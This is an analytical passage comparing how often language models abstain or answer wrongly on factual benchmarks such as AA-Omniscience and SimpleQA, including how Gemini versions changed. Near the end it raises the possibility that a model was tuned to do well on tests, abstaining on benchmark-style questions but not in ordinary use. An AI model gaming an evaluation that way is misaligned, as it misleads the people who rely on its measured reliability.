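This rate can rise even when a model makes no more errors. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30, for a rate of 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gets 30 wrong, but its rate rises to 75%. The hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

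### Two small models from OpenAI

In a summary of their paper on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%.

The two models seem to know about the same amount, since similar versions got nearly the same share of questions right in the paper when told to guess. A difference in knowledge therefore can't explain the gap in abstention. Different pretraining still might, because Kalai and colleagues don't say whether the models share a base. The newer model's abstention rate was 63% in the paper and 52% here, which gives some idea of how much these rates vary between tests.

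### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models on 6,000 factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tested them on models from many labs to make sure they were hard enough. The models had no search tool, and the prompt told them to answer only if they were confident, because abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer.

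Despite this instruction, all but one of the models attempted at least 65% of the questions. The main score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Only three models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

The table combines these results with later ones on the same questions. The figures for the newer models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a September 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. Some numbers are calculated from the published accuracy, score or hallucination rate, so they may be off by a point or two.

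| Assistant | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined or partly right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51 | 7 | 42 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 23 | 24 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51 |
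| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |

Models with similar accuracy differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon are 2 points apart in accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro gave about six times as many wrong answers. These differences are too large to be noise, since scores hardly changed when Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models.

Argon, Astra and Fable 5.1 have nearly the same net score, 43 or 44, because the test subtracts one point for each error. If it subtracted 3 points, Argon would score about 30, Astra 6 and Fable −5. With no penalty, Fable would come first. Fable gave about 33 more definite answers per 100 questions than Argon, 16 right and 17 wrong. A single model could produce both sets of results by changing how confident it must be before it answers, if it would get about half of those extra questions right. But Fable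 may also know more than Argon, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still give unreliable answers. Jackson and colleagues describe Claude 4.5 Haiku as more reliable than models of similar accuracy, but more than half of its definite answers were wrong, and it would have scored higher by declining every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the test, 1%, presumably because it declined almost everything. Kalai and colleagues note that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough.

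In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced this test with a new version of 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and changed the grading model. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores between the two versions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new test, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, according to the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives Carbon first place, but Carbon leads on the net score, with 54, rather than on the hallucination rate.

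Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new test, at 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 69%. Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, judging by its score and hallucination rate. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones.

### Successive versions of Gemini

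Google's releases come closest to showing the effects of changing or keeping the base model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3 Pro isn't a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier model. It also knew more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a 35% lower error rate on the part of Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark that tests knowledge stored in a model's weights (Google DeepMind, 2025). But both models had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience, as The Decoder reports. New pretraining had apparently given the model more knowledge without making it more likely to say when it didn't know an answer.

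Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". Its hallucination rate fell to 50%, while its accuracy stayed about the same (56% for the older model and 55% for the newer one, according to a later copy of the Artificial Analysis page). If the two models share a base, this is good evidence that training after the main pretraining can greatly change how often a model abstains.

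Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro, but almost as many right ones. Abstaining more often at random would have reduced right answers too, so the extra abstentions seem to have depended on an estimate of which answers were likely to be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro may already have had that estimate without using it, as the intermediate view suggests. But Google may instead have improved the estimate, or taught the model enough new facts to make up for right answers it lost by abstaining.

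We also can't be sure that the two models started from the same pretrained weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) uses the same phrase, "based on Gemini 3 Pro", for a cheaper and faster model. That model is probably smaller, so "based on" may cover more than further training of the same network. *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes that Google hasn't disclosed how it trained Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the change could have come from supervised examples, rewards or another round of pretraining.

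### The same model under different conditions

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Outside the programming questions, it checked whether the sources that the assistants cited existed and supported their claims. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed this check without web search, compared with about 30% with it. The model's training was the same in both cases, so comparing an assistant that can search with one that can't could produce a large difference unrelated to training.

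Fan and colleagues also found that letting models reason before answering reduced hallucination, though more reasoning didn't always help further. In AbstentionBench, models trained to reason abstained less often than the assistants they were built from. The two findings may be compatible, because the AbstentionBench models had been through extra training, while turning reasoning on leaves a model's weights unchanged. The studies also measured different outcomes, hallucination in one and abstention in the other. Reasoning could help a model find more facts that it can support without making it more likely to decline when it finds none.

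The amount of reasoning made little difference to the best scores on the original AA-Omniscience test. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" setting and 43 at "xhigh". Moving Fable 5.1 up one setting raised its accuracy by about 1 point.

### What developers aim for

OpenAI says in its Model Spec that it would rather its models indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than give "confident information that may be incorrect". Kalai and colleagues describe abstaining as part of humility, one of OpenAI's core values. These statements show that OpenAI wants its assistants to admit ignorance, but not how much it trains them to do so. They are also a poor guide to how a particular model behaves, since o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of SimpleQA questions.

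Meta has published more about its method. It trained Llama 3 to decline questions the model had got wrong. Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had a low hallucination rate and a better net score than newer models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which did better on general tests. This would be expected if the training worked, but Meta's model also differs from the others in its pretraining.

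A developer's approach can also change over time. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their rankings more to accuracy. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of about 73%. Part of the increase in hallucination rate may come from Fable correctly answering questions that earlier Claude models would have declined, since it got fewer questions wrong than Claude 4.1 Opus (24% versus 31%).

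Public rankings now give developers some reason to train models to abstain. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. Under these weights, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 would raise its expected score by answering one more only if it had more than about a 65% chance of being right. Gemini's hallucination rate fell after the test appeared, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. Fable's high rate doesn't fit that argument, and the timing alone can't show why Google changed its models.

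Google may also have trained Argon specifically to do well on tests. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report in which two sources raised this concern about the model, though not about AA-Omniscience in particular. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, which gives some protection against developers training on the published ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions in the new version differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for the results. The comparison wouldn't detect a model that had learned to abstain on this type of question but not in ordinary use.

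### Other differences between assistants

Assistants with similar accuracy may differ in how much they know, because a model that abstains may know some of the answers it withholds. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, got more SimpleQA questions right when given a stated rule that encouraged guessing. If Argon also withholds many right answers, it may know considerably more than Gemini 3 Pro, despite their similar accuracy. It would be fairer to also tell each model to answer every question.

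The prompt also affects the results. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction to abstain unless confident, so the test partly measures how strongly a model responds to that instruction. Moon's tests of small open models showed how much a single line of the prompt can change abstention. People who use an assistant through its own app usually give no such instruction, and the app may add a system prompt that changes when the model declines. An assistant's abstention rate on this test may therefore differ greatly from its rate in everyday use.

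Some results may come from more than one model. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.1 results "Default Fallback", and an earlier entry for Fable 5 names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. This suggests a different model answers some of the questions, perhaps when safety filters block the first model.

Most training data is private, so two assistants may also differ in pretraining far more than their shared use of the web suggests. Even so, it would be hard to explain the whole spread, especially the change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, by differences in web text. The spread is good evidence that developers can greatly change how often an assistant abstains, even when pretraining is similar. It is much weaker evidence about where the assistant's estimate of its own knowledge comes from, because two models with the same estimate can have very different thresholds for answering.
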